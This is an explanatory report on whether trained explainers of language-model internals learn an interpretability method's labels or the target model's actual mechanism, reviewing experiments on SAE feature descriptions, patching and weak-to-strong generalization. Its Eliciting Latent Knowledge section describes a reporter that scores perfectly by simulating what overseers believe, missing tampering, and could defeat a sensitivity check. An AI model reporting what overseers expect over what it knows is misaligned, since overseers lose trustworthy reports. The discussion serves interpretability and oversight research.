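# Whether trained explainers learn an interpretability method's outputs or the model's mechanism

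## What a trained explainer is and what is in question

A trained explainer is a language model, or a small module added to one, that researchers have trained to describe in words what happens inside a language model, called the target model. The explainer often starts as a copy of the target model, but researchers can also start with a different model. Interpretability methods use measurement and experiment to find out what a network's internal numbers represent and how they affect its output. To train an explainer, researchers run one such method (the target method) on thousands of cases, treat each result as the correct answer (the label), and train the explainer to reproduce the labels. The explainer can then answer a new question in a few words without anyone running the method again.

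Explainers of this kind often score well on held-out examples, but researchers have not agreed on what the scores mean. An explainer could score well by predicting the interpretability method's output, including its errors, by learning the fact about the target model that the method is meant to measure, or in some other way.

### The methods that supply the labels

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it produces a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes activations as the long lists of numbers between the words going in and the words coming out. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model common in this research, an activation has 4,096 numbers. For example, when the model processes "Paris is the capital of", the 4,096 numbers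 at layer 15 for the token "Paris" are one activation.

Nobody can read such a list directly. Researchers often break it up with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. They call these directions SAE features, and many of them match a recognisable concept. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* describes a well-known feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that is active when a text mentions the Golden Gate Bridge or an image shows it.

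From here on, this report uses a simpler feature as its example. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) imagine a direction $v$ that is active on the tokens "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" and could suitably be described as "city names". They measure how active $v$ is on a token by the inner product $\langle h, v\rangle$, where $h$ is the activation at that token. The inner product is large when $h$ points the same way as $v$.

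Researchers use another language model to write the descriptions, because one SAE for one layer of Llama-3.1-8B has about 131,000 features, far too many for human labellers. The approach goes back to OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, a 2023 project in which GPT-4 described all 307,200 neurons of the older model GPT-2. In the version that EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, developed for SAE features, a program collects passages on which the feature is active and marks the tokens responsible. A language model then writes down the pattern it finds, and the result is called an automatic feature description. For the direction $v$, the passages might concern flights to Tokyo and rents in NYC, with the city marked in each, and the description would be "city names".

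To check a description, researchers use a second model as a simulator. The simulator receives the description $E$ and a text $x$, and predicts how active the feature will be on each token $t$. The simulator score is the correlation between these predictions $\hat a$ and the true activations $a_v$, averaged over texts:

$$\text{score}(E) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\operatorname{corr}_t\big(a_v(x,t),\ \hat a(x,t,E)\big)\big]$$

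For example, the true activations of $v$ on the five words of "flights from Tokyo to Paris" might be 0, 0, 8, 0 and 6. A simulator given the description "city names" might predict 0, 0, 10, 0 and 10. The correlation between the true and predicted activations is then 0.98, out of a maximum of 1.

Suppose instead that $v$ responds only to large financial centres. The five words would not reveal that the description is too broad. If the text continues with "via Leeds", the true activation on "Leeds" is 0 but the simulator predicts 10, and the correlation drops to 0.72. An overly broad description therefore lowers the score only on texts that contain a counterexample, and such texts may be rare in a random sample. EleutherAI makes the same criticism of simulation scoring, using the example of a feature that is active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop"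 is wrong about every other use of the word but can still score highly.

Other faults are more fundamental than breadth. EleutherAI found a feature in Pythia, a small open model, that was active on function words and punctuation marks with no visible pattern. The feature made sense only from its effect on the output, where it raised the probability of "she" and "her". A method that uses only the inputs that activate a feature will mislabel features like this one, however many passages it collects. OpenAI acknowledged the general limit in its original project, where descriptions cover what a neuron responds to but not the mechanism that produces the response, so even a high-scoring description may be "simply describing a correlation" and fail on unfamiliar text. Only just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had a description that scored at least 0.8.

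Two further methods work by intervention. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) defines activation patching as overwriting some activations during a run of the model with activations saved from a run on a different input, and observing how the output changes. For example, a researcher runs the target model on "Rome is the capital of" and saves an activation at the token "Rome", then runs "Paris is the capital of" with that activation in place of the one at "Paris". If the output changes from "France" to "Italy", the activation carried the information that mattered for the output.

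Input ablation removes part of the input instead. Li, Guo and colleagues add a line such as "Hint: B" to a multiple-choice question, then delete it and see whether the target model's answer changes.

Some of these methods produce more fallible labels than others. A feature description is a language model's guess from a sample of passages, so it can be false. A patching or ablation result records what the target model did under a specific change, and the record is true if the experiment was run properly. The error can come in inferring from that result how the model normally works, and Heimersheim and Nanda devote most of their advice to this step. Feature descriptions therefore show most clearly how an explainer can copy a method's outputs and still be wrong about the target model.

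### How the training works

Li, Guo and colleagues state the set-up in a general form that covers all three methods. Let $M$ be the target model and $q$ a question about it, such as "what inputs activate direction $v$ at layer 15?". The target method is a function $T$ that takes the model and the question and returns an explanation:

$$T : (M, q) \mapsto E$$

For the running example, $T(M,q)$ is the phrase "city names". The explainer is a model that assigns a probability $p(E \mid q)$ to every possible explanation given the question. Training adjusts its weights to minimise

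$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_q\big[\log p\big(T(M,q) \mid q\big)\big]$$

which is the average, over training questions, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the explainer gives to the label. If it gives "city names" a probability of 0.9, the loss on that example is about 0.1. At a probability of 0.01 the loss is 4.6.

The target model enters this formula only through the method's output and whatever piece of the model the question contains. No term measures whether the label is true. If $v$ really responds to financial centres, an explainer that puts nearly all its probability on "financial centres" incurs the loss of 4.6, and training pushes it towards "city names". The explainer may still avoid the method's mistakes, since it may find a rule that fits most labels and departs from the bad ones. But where a label is wrong, the objective does not reward the correct answer.

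Li, Guo and colleagues formally define the feature-description method as a search for the description with the highest simulator score. But the labels they used were existing descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public database of SAE features, and these may not be the best available.

The explainer takes a question in ordinary words, often with a vector inserted as if it were one of the words. A language model normally starts by looking up a stored vector for each token. Li, Guo and colleagues replace one of these vectors with $v$, so that the explainer processes a prompt that means roughly "at layer 15, this direction is active on", where "this direction" is $v$ itself. If the explainer's vectors have a different number of dimensions from the target model's, a linear map trained with the explainer converts one to the other. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) use a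 variant in which the prompt contains the layer number, a row of placeholder tokens and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" They scale the target model's activations to match the size of the explainer's own, then add them to the explainer's activations at the placeholders.

For a patching question, the explainer receives the sentence, the position and layers of the change, and the vector that the researcher swapped in. For an ablation question, it receives only the text of the multiple-choice problem and the hint. The explainer always outputs a short piece of text. For a feature, this is a phrase like "city names". For patching and ablation, it is a statement of whether the target model's output changes and, if so, to what.

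### What the explainer may have learned

Suppose the trained explainer receives $v$, which was not among its training examples, and outputs "city names". It could have arrived at this answer in several ways.

The explainer may have learned what the method's outputs look like. If so, after training on thousands of vectors paired with their descriptions, it gives each new vector the kind of phrase the method would produce. It therefore copies the method, including biases such as a tendency toward broad categories.

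The explainer may be working from the input text. An activation usually preserves much of the text that produced it, so an explainer can recover that text and answer from it alone. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tests for this shortcut, known as text inversion. A bare direction like $v$ does not come from a single input, but it resembles the activations at "Tokyo" and "Paris", and an explainer that can recover those words from it has most of what it needs. An ablation question already includes the whole text, so the explainer has nothing to recover. A patching question includes the sentence that the researcher altered, "Paris is the capital of", but not the one that supplied the swapped-in vector, so an explainer that takes this shortcut has to recover "Rome" from the vector.

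The explainer could supply the rest from its own world knowledge. It is a language model, so once it has "Tokyo" and "Paris" it can fill in the category without drawing on the target model. In the patching example, an explainer that associates Rome with Italy can predict that the output will change to "Italy", and it will be right whenever the target model makes the same association. If the target model had wrongly learned that Rome is the capital of Spain, the explainer would still answer "Italy".

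The explainer may instead be tracking the mechanism, meaning that its answer depends on the target model's actual computation and stays right where the method goes wrong. For $v$, the answer would then depend on which tokens produce activity along that direction in that model. It is less obvious how an explainer could do this from a vector alone. One proposal is that an explainer that began as a copy of the target model still processes $v$ much as the target model does. It would then have privileged access, an advantage in explaining itself that another model trained on the same data lacks. Li, Guo and colleagues designed their experiments to look for such an advantage.

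An explainer could do more than one of these things. For example, it could decode $v$ into a few words, apply its own knowledge to them, and phrase the result in the style of Neuronpedia's explanations. It could also rely on different sources for different questions.

### Why held-out examples do not settle it

The usual test is to hold out some examples from training and compare the explainer's answers on them with their labels. Li, Guo and colleagues held out 1,550 SAE features, 50 per layer. These features came from the same SAEs as the training features, and their descriptions came from the same database. A language model rated how closely each answer matched the label, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25.

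Suppose a held-out feature is active on "Osaka", "Chicago" and "Lyon", and its label is "names of cities". An explainer that copies the method was trained on similar vectors with similar labels, so it outputs "city names". One that decodes the vector into words gets "Osaka" and "Chicago", then uses world knowledge to summarize them as "city names". One that tracks the mechanism also outputs "city names", because the label is correct here. The judge gives all three full marks.

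Held-out features can also closely resemble features in the training set. When Anthropic measured distances between features in Claude 3 Sonnet, the features nearest to the Golden Gate Bridge feature included ones for Alcatraz Island and Ghirardelli Square, two other San Francisco landmarks. So a held-out city feature will probably have similar features in the training set. Li, Guo and colleagues tested a baseline that finds the most similar training feature and repeats its description word for word. It scored 58.5 out of 100, against about 76 for a trained copy of the target model. The difference is good evidence that the explainer does more than copy the nearest feature's description. It is much weaker evidence about the target model's computation, because an explainer that had learned general patterns in the method's descriptions would also beat the baseline.

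When the label is wrong, the test can favour the worse explainer. If the feature active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" responds only to financial centres but is labelled "city names", the explainer that copies the label gets full marks and the one that tracks the mechanism loses marks. A disagreement set consists of examples like this, where two candidate sources of the right answer disagree. Only these examples can distinguish the two sources. Researchers can identify few of them in an ordinary held-out sample, because they would presumably have corrected any labels they knew were wrong.

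The answer matters most to people who want an explainer because the method is too expensive or too unreliable. EleutherAI estimated that simulation scoring for a million features would cost between 4,700 and 96,000 US dollars at July 2024 prices, depending on the model. An explainer that copies the method well could save much of such costs on features similar to those in its training set. If the method is unreliable, a copy would repeat its mistakes in fluent prose, and only an explainer that tracks the model's mechanism would be an improvement.

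## The view that explainers learn to reproduce the method

On the simplest view, a model trained to output a method's labels learns to predict those labels. The training loss supports this view because, with unlimited data and a flexible enough explainer, the loss is lowest when the explainer gives each label exactly as often as the method would. If the method makes errors that the explainer can predict from the question, the best explainer makes the same errors.

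### What the training loss selects

A method need not return the same label every time. Two runs of the feature-description method on the direction $v$ may sample different passages and give "city names" and "financial centres". Let $P(E \mid q)$ be the probability that the method returns the explanation $E$ to the question $q$, and let $p(E \mid q)$ be the probability that the explainer gives it. The average loss then splits into two parts:

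$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_q\big[H\big(P(\cdot \mid q)\big)\big] + \mathbb{E}_q\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot \mid q)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid q)\big)\big]$$

The first part is the entropy of the method's labels, which measures how much they vary from run to run and does not depend on the explainer. The second part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the explainer's probabilities are from the method's. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. The loss is therefore lowest when $p(E \mid q) = P(E \mid q)$, the conditional distribution of the method's output given what the explainer sees.

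Suppose $v$ responds only to financial centres, but the method returns "city names" on 80% of runs and "financial centres" on the other 20%. An explainer that gives the two phrases probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 has an average loss of 0.50, the lowest possible. An explainer that gives the correct phrase 0.99 and the wrong one 0.01 has a loss of 3.69.

Some explainers output numbers and train on squared error instead. If $y$ is the label, $f(q)$ the explainer's output and $m(q) = \mathbb{E}[y \mid q]$ the average label for that question, then

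$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(q) - y)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(f(q) - m(q))^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(y - m(q))^2\big]$$

Only the first term on the right depends on the explainer, and it is zero when $f(q) = m(q)$, so the best explainer outputs the method's average answer.

Both results depend on what the question contains. An ablation question, for example, contains nothing from inside the target model. If the target model follows the hint on 60% of the problems that look alike to the explainer, the best the explainer can do is give "the answer changes" a probability of 0.6 for each one.

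### Random and systematic errors

An explainer that learns to predict the method's outputs can still be more accurate than the method's individual labels if the errors in those labels don't follow a pattern it can detect.

Take 1,000 features, each of which responds either to all cities or only to financial centres, and suppose the explainer could in principle work out which from the vector. In one version, the method picks the wrong phrase for 30% of the features at random. Among vectors that respond to financial centres, 70% of the labels are then correct. The explainer learns probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and if it outputs the more probable phrase it is right every time. (If it drew its answers at random in those proportions, it would be wrong 30% of the time again.)

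In the other version, the method is right about every feature in the lower layers and wrong about every feature in the top layers, which contain 30% of all features. The prompt includes the layer number, so the explainer can distinguish top-layer features from the rest. The training data always gives the wrong phrase for a top-layer feature, and the explainer learns it as if it were right.

| | Random errors | Systematic errors |
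|---|---|---|
| Labels that are correct | 70% | 70% |
| Lowest possible loss | 0.61 | 0 |
| Explainer's agreement with held-out labels | 70% | 100% |
| Explainer's answers that are correct | 100% | 70% |

The held-out score ranks these two explainers in the wrong order.

A method's errors can be systematic even when its sampling is random. Suppose that one passage in a hundred mentions a small city on which $v$ is inactive, and that the method samples 20 passages. It will miss every such passage on about 82% of runs, and on those runs it will label $v$ "city names". Nearly all the errors go the same way, so the most common label is wrong, and more labels of the same kind will not correct it.

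Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested this distinction in *Stochastic Amortization*, using explainers for image classifiers. The explainers produced feature attributions, which score how much each part of an input contributed to a prediction. In this literature, a "feature" is a part of the input, not a direction found by a sparse autoencoder. They divided each image into 196 patches and scored each patch by its Shapley value, which is its average effect on the prediction when added to different sets of the other patches. There are too many sets to try them all, so existing methods estimate the value from a sample. Covert and colleagues trained a network to output the scores directly, using noisy, quickly computed estimates as labels.

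They proved a bound on the result. Let $\tilde{\mathcal{L}}$ be the explainer's squared error against the noisy labels and $\mathcal{L}^*$ its squared error against the exact values. Let $N$ be the variance of the labels around their own average, and $B$ the squared distance between that average and the exact values, which is the labels' bias. Then

$$\Big(\sqrt{\tilde{\mathcal{L}} - N} - \sqrt{B}\Big)^2 \le \mathcal{L}^* \le \Big(\sqrt{\tilde{\mathcal{L}} - N} + \sqrt{B}\Big)^2$$

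An explainer that fits the labels as well as possible has $\tilde{\mathcal{L}} = N$, which leaves an error of exactly $B$. Bias determines which function the explainer learns, while noise only slows training.

The experiments supported this. The KernelSHAP estimator has a bias that shrinks as the sample grows, and an explainer trained on its labels from 512 samples per image was about as accurate as running KernelSHAP with 20,000 samples. The SGD-Shapley estimator has a bias that does not become negligible. Its labels were worse to learn from, even though they often had the lowest squared error of the three estimators that Covert and colleagues compared. Explainers trained on them were less accurate than the labels themselves on all four measures.

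"Exact" here means the output of KernelSHAP after a million samples, so the good explainers had recovered what the method would return if run for much longer. Averaging away the noise does not show whether Shapley values correctly describe how the classifier works.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, found a similar contrast in classification. They trained strong models (students) on labels from weaker ones (supervisors). In one controlled experiment, the supervisor was a linear classifier that used only some of the numbers in a language model's activations, while the student used all of them and could therefore reproduce the supervisor exactly. The student was barely more accurate than its supervisor. When the researchers instead used correct labels, some of which they had flipped at random to match the supervisor's accuracy, the student became much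 more accurate than its labels.

Another experiment tried to make imitation trivial by writing the supervisor's answer into the prompt. Success was measured by how much of the gap the student closed between the supervisor's accuracy and the accuracy of the same student trained on correct labels. On average, the student closed about 20% of the gap on the original tasks, but only 0.2% when the prompt contained the supervisor's answer. Some faults in feature descriptions, such as a habit of choosing broad categories, may be nearly as easy to predict as an answer written in the prompt.

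### Good scores without a correct explanation

The problem would remain even if the labels had no errors. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) gave the best-known version of this argument in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine a model that predicts what a security camera guarding a diamond will show. Researchers attach a reporter, an extra output that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?", and train it on answers from people who watched the video. If a plan involves tampering with the camera, the model's internal state could represent the theft while the video looks normal.

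"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator translates what the model's internal state represents about the room into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person watching the video would answer. The two give the same answers on every case that people judge correctly, so they have the same loss and the training data cannot favour either. They differ only where a person would be fooled, and those are the cases where the reporter would be most useful.

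If an interpretability method replaces the person, the human simulator becomes a method simulator, and the direct translator becomes an explainer that tracks the mechanism. Any systematic error in the labels then makes the simulator fit them better, because it reproduces the error and the translator does not. As a rough guide, Christiano and colleagues suggest that if an honest reporter needs 10,000 examples to learn its task, an error rate well below one in 10,000 is clearly tolerable. Automatic descriptions are far less accurate than that, judging by the low simulator scores in OpenAI's original project.

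Their argument is about the worst case. They reject a training strategy as soon as they can construct one plausible situation in which it fails, and they say it is not obvious which reporter training would find. So they show that a reporter could get a perfect score through simulation, but not that this is the usual outcome.

In at least one clear case, training did find an unwanted solution. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, studied explainers made of two networks trained together. A selector picks a few parts of the input as important, and a predictor then has to name the correct class from those parts alone. The reasoning is that if the predictor succeeds, the selector must have chosen the parts that matter.

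Jethani and colleagues trained one such system, L2X, to select a single pixel from each image of a handwritten digit. The predictor named the digit with 96% accuracy, although the content of one pixel is not enough to identify a digit. The selector had in effect classified the digit itself and used the pixel's position to encode the answer. They also proved that when the input fully determines the class and there are at least as many input features as classes, the optimal solution for such a system with a penalty on each selected feature is to select at most one feature.

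In a related failure, the selector omits an input that matters. In their medical example, a blood test for heart injury determines whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray better predicts a patient's risk. A selector can pick the scan for some patients and the X-ray for others without ever picking the blood test, because its choice between them already conveys the blood test's result.

L2X was not trained on labels from another method, so it is not an example of an explainer copying a method. It is still relevant because its designers chose the training objective to measure whether explanations were faithful, and the system met that objective without being faithful. Jethani and colleagues instead scored the selections with a separate predictor, trained on randomly chosen parts of the input so that it could not learn the code. The same precaution makes sense for any explainer that is trained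 together with the model that grades it.

### Why an explainer might depart from the method

The main reply is that real training does not reach the optimum. An explainer has limited data and capacity, and it starts from a pretrained model that learns some functions much more easily than others. Under the bound from Covert and colleagues, an imperfect copy of the labels' average can be closer to the truth than a perfect one, or further from it, depending on where it departs from the labels. If the labels have a squared bias of 4, a perfect copy of their average has an error of 4, while an explainer that misses that average by a squared distance of 1 has an error between 1 and 9.

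Where an explainer departs from the method's outputs, pretraining could make it more accurate. When Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, it typically recovered about half of the accuracy gap on language tasks. Larger students repeated fewer of the supervisor's mistakes, even though they had more capacity to learn them. The students may already have had a good representation of the correct answer from pretraining, and using it may have been easier than learning another model's mistakes. For the weakest supervisor and strongest student, adding a loss term that rewarded confident disagreement with the supervisor raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%.

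Other results from the same project support the copying view. The students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they had learned some of the supervisors' errors. When the gap between the two models was large, accuracy often rose early in training and then fell before the student had seen all the data once. When predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap.

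These experiments date from 2023, and later work has mostly refined the theory. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the student's error and traces its main limits to the weak model and the training objective. It also states that too much training makes the student overfit the weak labels. For a related setting, it includes a proof that, under certain assumptions, the student beats its teacher by at least the amount by which the two disagree. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) describes two routes to improvement, correcting wrong labels and extending to cases the labels do not cover. None of these results implies that explainers of language models will improve on their labels, which would have to be tested on the explainers themselves.

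Pretraining may help explainers less than it helped the student models studied by Burns and colleagues. They cautioned that their students had probably seen similar tasks in pretraining, and that future models might imitate human supervisors better than these students imitated small models. Both cautions seem stronger for explainers. Pretraining text contains a great deal about cities but very little about what a given direction in layer 15 responds to. It also contains many short summaries like those a description-writing model produces, so the method's style should be easy to imitate.

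The other part of the reply is that an explainer that starts as a copy of the target model already contains the computation it has to describe, and using that computation might be easier than learning to predict the method from scratch. Christiano and colleagues considered this for their reporter. A direct translator can use conclusions that the model has already reached, while a human simulator has to work through a person's reasoning from the video, so a penalty on computing time might favour the translator. But they found that translation could take more work than simulating a person if the model's internal representation is very large and unlike the human one. They also found that the model may already be able to predict human behaviour well, in which case the simulator can reuse its computation too.

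Experiments on image classifiers provide limited evidence on this point. Covert and colleagues initialised their explainer with the classifier's own weights and added new output layers, so it had much of the target's computation from the start. It still learned the biased function when the labels were biased. A language model that writes descriptions is a very different system, but the result shows that access to the target's computation alone is not enough to overcome systematic errors in the labels.

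An explainer that copies a method's outputs could also hold better knowledge internally. Burns and colleagues trained linear classifiers on their models' final activations, using correct labels. The classifiers reached 72% accuracy on the original models and 78% on models first trained on a weak supervisor's labels. Training on these flawed labels had made the correct answers easier to extract, even though the models' own answers reproduced some of the labels' errors. An explainer that answers "city names" might likewise hold information that points to financial centres.

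The reply shows that explainers do not inevitably copy the method. It gives much weaker reason to think that an explainer that departs from the method will describe the model's mechanism instead, since the explainer could just as well rely on the input text or its own world knowledge.

### What the view predicts

The clearest prediction of this view is that when the method is wrong in a recognisable way, the explainer should confidently repeat the error on new examples. An explainer that tracks the model's mechanism should give the right answer instead, and one that relies on the text or on world knowledge should give whatever answer fits the words. Researchers could test this by planting errors, for instance by changing the labels of all top-layer features in the training set and then asking the explainer about top-layer features it has not seen.

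A second prediction of the copying view is that changing the method should change the explainer's errors. Suppose researchers train two copies of the same model to explain the same target model, one on descriptions written from 5 passages and the other on descriptions written from 500. The descriptions written from 5 passages will be too broad more often. If explainers copy the method, the first explainer should also be too broad more often on new features. If both explainers track the mechanism, their answers should largely agree, because the target model is the same.

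The copying view also predicts that more training will make some answers worse. As the explainer fits the method's labels better, it should agree with the method more often on the cases the method mislabelled, and so get more of them wrong. Burns and colleagues saw this pattern in their student models when the gap between student and supervisor was large.

An explainer that copied the method well would change its answers along with the target model's activations, because the method's outputs depend on the target model too. Such changes therefore wouldn't count against the view. Even an explainer that ignored what the activations represent could vary its answers with them. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* raises this objection to a proposal to reward reporters for sensitivity to the model's internal state. A human simulator could use that state as a random seed to choose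 among the answers a person would find plausible.

The view is weakest for activation patching, where the labels accurately record the target model's behaviour. An explainer that predicted every label correctly would also be right about that behaviour. However, the loss scores only the explainer's answers, not how it reaches them. The explainer might run something close to the target model's own computation, or rely on regularities that hold for the kinds of sentences in its training set but fail on others.

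## The view that explainers report the model's own computation

On the opposing view, an explainer that starts as a copy of the target model learns to put into words what it can already access, so it should explain that model more accurately than a different model trained on the same labels. Li, Guo and colleagues call this the privileged access hypothesis, which holds that models that learn to explain themselves "can do so more accurately than other models trained to explain them".

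This hypothesis is only about scores and doesn't explain why one explainer should do better. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives a stronger version, in which a model interpreting itself can access internal variables and intermediate computations that nobody could reliably recover from its behaviour alone. Such access would explain a higher score, but it isn't the only possible explanation.

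The term "self-explanation" is also slightly imprecise, because training changes the explainer's weights while the target stays fixed. The explainer is therefore a modified copy describing the original. Li and colleagues accept this because they want explanations of the model as it was before training.

### Describing features

In the main experiment, five models learned to describe SAE features of Llama-3.1-8B. One was Llama-3.1-8B itself. Two were close relatives, the earlier release Llama-3-8B and an "Instruct" version trained further to follow instructions. The others were Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger model from the same family, and Qwen3-8B, a similarly sized model from another developer.

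Li and colleagues tested the explainers on three kinds of vector. The held-out SAE features resembled the training data. Full activations, taken from web text, contain everything the model represents at one token and usually mix many features. For activation differences, they took pairs of sentences such as "Paris is the capital of" and "Rome is the capital of" and subtracted one activation from the other to isolate the effect of the changed word. The explainers had not trained on full activations or differences. Neither kind has a reference description, so Li and colleagues scored these explanations only with the simulator.

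One baseline was the nearest-neighbour lookup, which repeats the description of the most similar training feature. Another was SelfIE, which inserts the vector into an untrained copy of Llama-3.1-8B and asks what the "word" means. SelfIE is sensitive to the vector's length, so Li and colleagues tried five lengths and kept the best answer each time. All scores below are out of 100.

| Explainer | Held-out features (judge) | Held-out features (simulator) | Full activations | Activation differences |
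|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target) | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 42.7 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random projection | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, pre-trained projection | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Nearest neighbour | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 | 18.5 |
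| SelfIE (untrained Llama-3.1-8B) | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 | 21.0 |

The target clearly beat Qwen3-8B, and it beat the 70B model on most measures despite being much smaller. But Llama-3-8B did about as well as the target on all four measures, and it should have done worse if the target's advantage came from being the target model. By the simulator's measure, several explainers matched or beat the labels they had trained on.

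Explainers built from other models did worst on full activations. Qwen scored 21.1, while an untrained copy of the target scored 43.3 and simple lookup scored 38.9. Much of what Qwen had learned about describing single SAE features therefore failed to carry over to the activations those features came from.

A smaller replication used Gemma-2-9B as the target. Gemma scored 43.5 on its own held-out features, against 34.5 for Llama-3.1-8B, which is consistent with the hypothesis. But Gemma's Instruct version scored 57.1, nearly 14 points more than the target. Li and colleagues attribute this to abilities added by instruction training. Those abilities evidently mattered more than being the same model as the target, so a six-point difference between Llama and Qwen could also partly reflect general skill at the task.

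### Learning from a few examples

The target's advantage was much larger when training data was scarce. Li and colleagues retrained the explainers on 1,024 features per layer, 0.8% of the full training set. Llama-3.1-8B reached 71% of its final judge score, compared with 55% for the nearest-neighbour lookup and 35% for Qwen.

Each percentage is relative to a different final score. Converted to judge scores, they are roughly 54 for Llama, 25 for Qwen and 32 for the lookup. The gap between Llama and Qwen was about 30 points with little data and 6 points with all of it, so Qwen could learn from examples most of what it lacked at the start.

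Llama had much of its head start before any training. The untrained SelfIE baseline scored 40 with the judge. On full activations it scored 43.3, while the explainer trained on 0.8% of the features scored about 44. Their simulator scores on held-out features were also nearly equal, at 36.4 and about 36. SelfIE's scores are raised by choosing the best of five answers, so training probably achieved more than these figures suggest. Still, an untrained copy of Llama can evidently read many of its own vectors when they are inserted in place of a word.

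This is useful in practice whatever the cause, because the method's labels take a lot of compute to produce. Li and colleagues estimate that self-explanation needs about a hundredth as many of them as nearest-neighbour lookup.

### How similar activation spaces could produce the advantage

A model processes each text through a running vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. Li and colleagues took $v$ from the target's residual stream and inserted it at the start of the explainer's. If the two models use the same directions for the same concepts, the explainer receives a vector close to one it would have produced itself when reading about cities. It can then describe $v$ much as it would describe an ordinary word.

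Suppose that on the same text $x$ the activations of the explainer and the target are related by a linear map $A$:

$$h^{\text{explainer}}(x) \approx A\,h^{\text{target}}(x)$$

The explainer can access the vector $Av$ but not necessarily $v$. If the explainer is a copy of the target model, $A$ is the identity and $Av = v$, so no translation is needed. A different model has to learn a projection $\Pi$ close to $A$ before it can use its own information about cities.

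Qwen had to learn such a projection for each layer, starting from random numbers. Li and colleagues say they used one because the two models' vectors differ in size, but their appendix lists 4,096 numbers per activation for both. Qwen would have needed a projection anyway, because two networks trained from different random starts can't be expected to use the same directions for the same concepts.

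The size of this task could by itself explain the data-efficiency result. A map from 4,096 numbers to 4,096 numbers has about 16.8 million entries, and training on 1,024 vectors determines it in at most 1,024 of the 4,096 dimensions. Held-out features resemble training features, so Qwen wouldn't fail on all of them, but it should do badly at first and catch up as the examples cover more of the space, which is what happened on held-out features.

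The 70B model provides the most direct evidence. Li and colleagues trained one version with a random projection and another with a projection first fitted to bring the two models' activations on web text as close together as possible. The fitted projection raised the judge score from 63.9 to 74.1 and the score on full activations from 12.6 to 33.8. The 70B model matched the target on the simulator score for held-out features. The fitting used only pairs of activations on the same text, not descriptions of the target's features or experiments on its computation.

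The 70B model still did worse on the other measures, and much worse on full activations (33.8 against 49.7). This might be because the target has some further advantage, or because a single linear map per layer is too crude, since the activations still differed a great deal after the projection. The random-projection version may also look worse than it should. It trained only through low-rank updates, a restricted kind of weight change, which probably left much of the random projection in place.

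Li and colleagues measured the similarity between two models by running both on the same texts and taking inner products of their activations at the same layer and token. Similarity to the target was 96.6% for Llama-3-8B, 85.3% for the Instruct version, 21.5% for the 70B model with the fitted projection, and 0.1% for Qwen. A second measure, which compares how the target's SAE features activate in each model, ranked the four in the same order. Explainers more similar to the target generally produced better descriptions.

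With so few models, similarity is hard to separate from everything else the Llama models share. Two networks trained from independent random starts would be very unlikely to reach 96.6%, so Meta very probably made Llama-3.1-8B by continuing to train Llama-3-8B. This fits Li and colleagues' account that the newer model was trained further on longer texts. Llama-3-8B therefore probably shares most of the target's mechanism as well as its directions. Its score shows that the explainer can be a different model from the target, but not whether the shared mechanism or the shared directions help.

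Two models can share a mechanism but represent the same concept with different vectors. Suppose an engineer rotated the activation space of a copy of Llama-3.1-8B, replacing every activation $h$ with $Rh$ and adjusting the weights to compensate. The copy would compute the same outputs by the same steps. But it would represent "city names" by $Rv$ instead of $v$, so it would probably misread $v$ if a researcher inserted it. In the experiment, it would look like a different model that needs a projection, even though its mechanism is identical to the target's.

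A model could use the same directions as the target but compute them differently. For example, $v$ might be active on all cities in this model but only on financial centres in the target. Given $v$, this model could output "city names", describing what $v$ means in its own processing. Its descriptions would match the target's on most features, so it would score nearly as well as the target. A model with a similar activation space can therefore score highly without any access to the target's mechanism.

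A smaller finding also suggests that the explainer reads vectors as if they were words. In early experiments, Li and colleagues tried to explain features from components of the target outside the residual stream, and the explainers did poorly, though general knowledge of the model's computation should have helped there too. They hypothesize that the vector has to go into the same type of location it came from. They give no figures for these trials, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

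The layer number in the prompt also had little effect. When Li and colleagues removed it for 100 test features, the new descriptions matched the originals on 77.3% of tokens. With an incorrect layer number, they matched on 75.2%. An explainer that determines which inputs activate $v$ at a particular layer might depend more on the layer number. But it might also infer the layer from the vector and ignore the number, so this is weak evidence either way.

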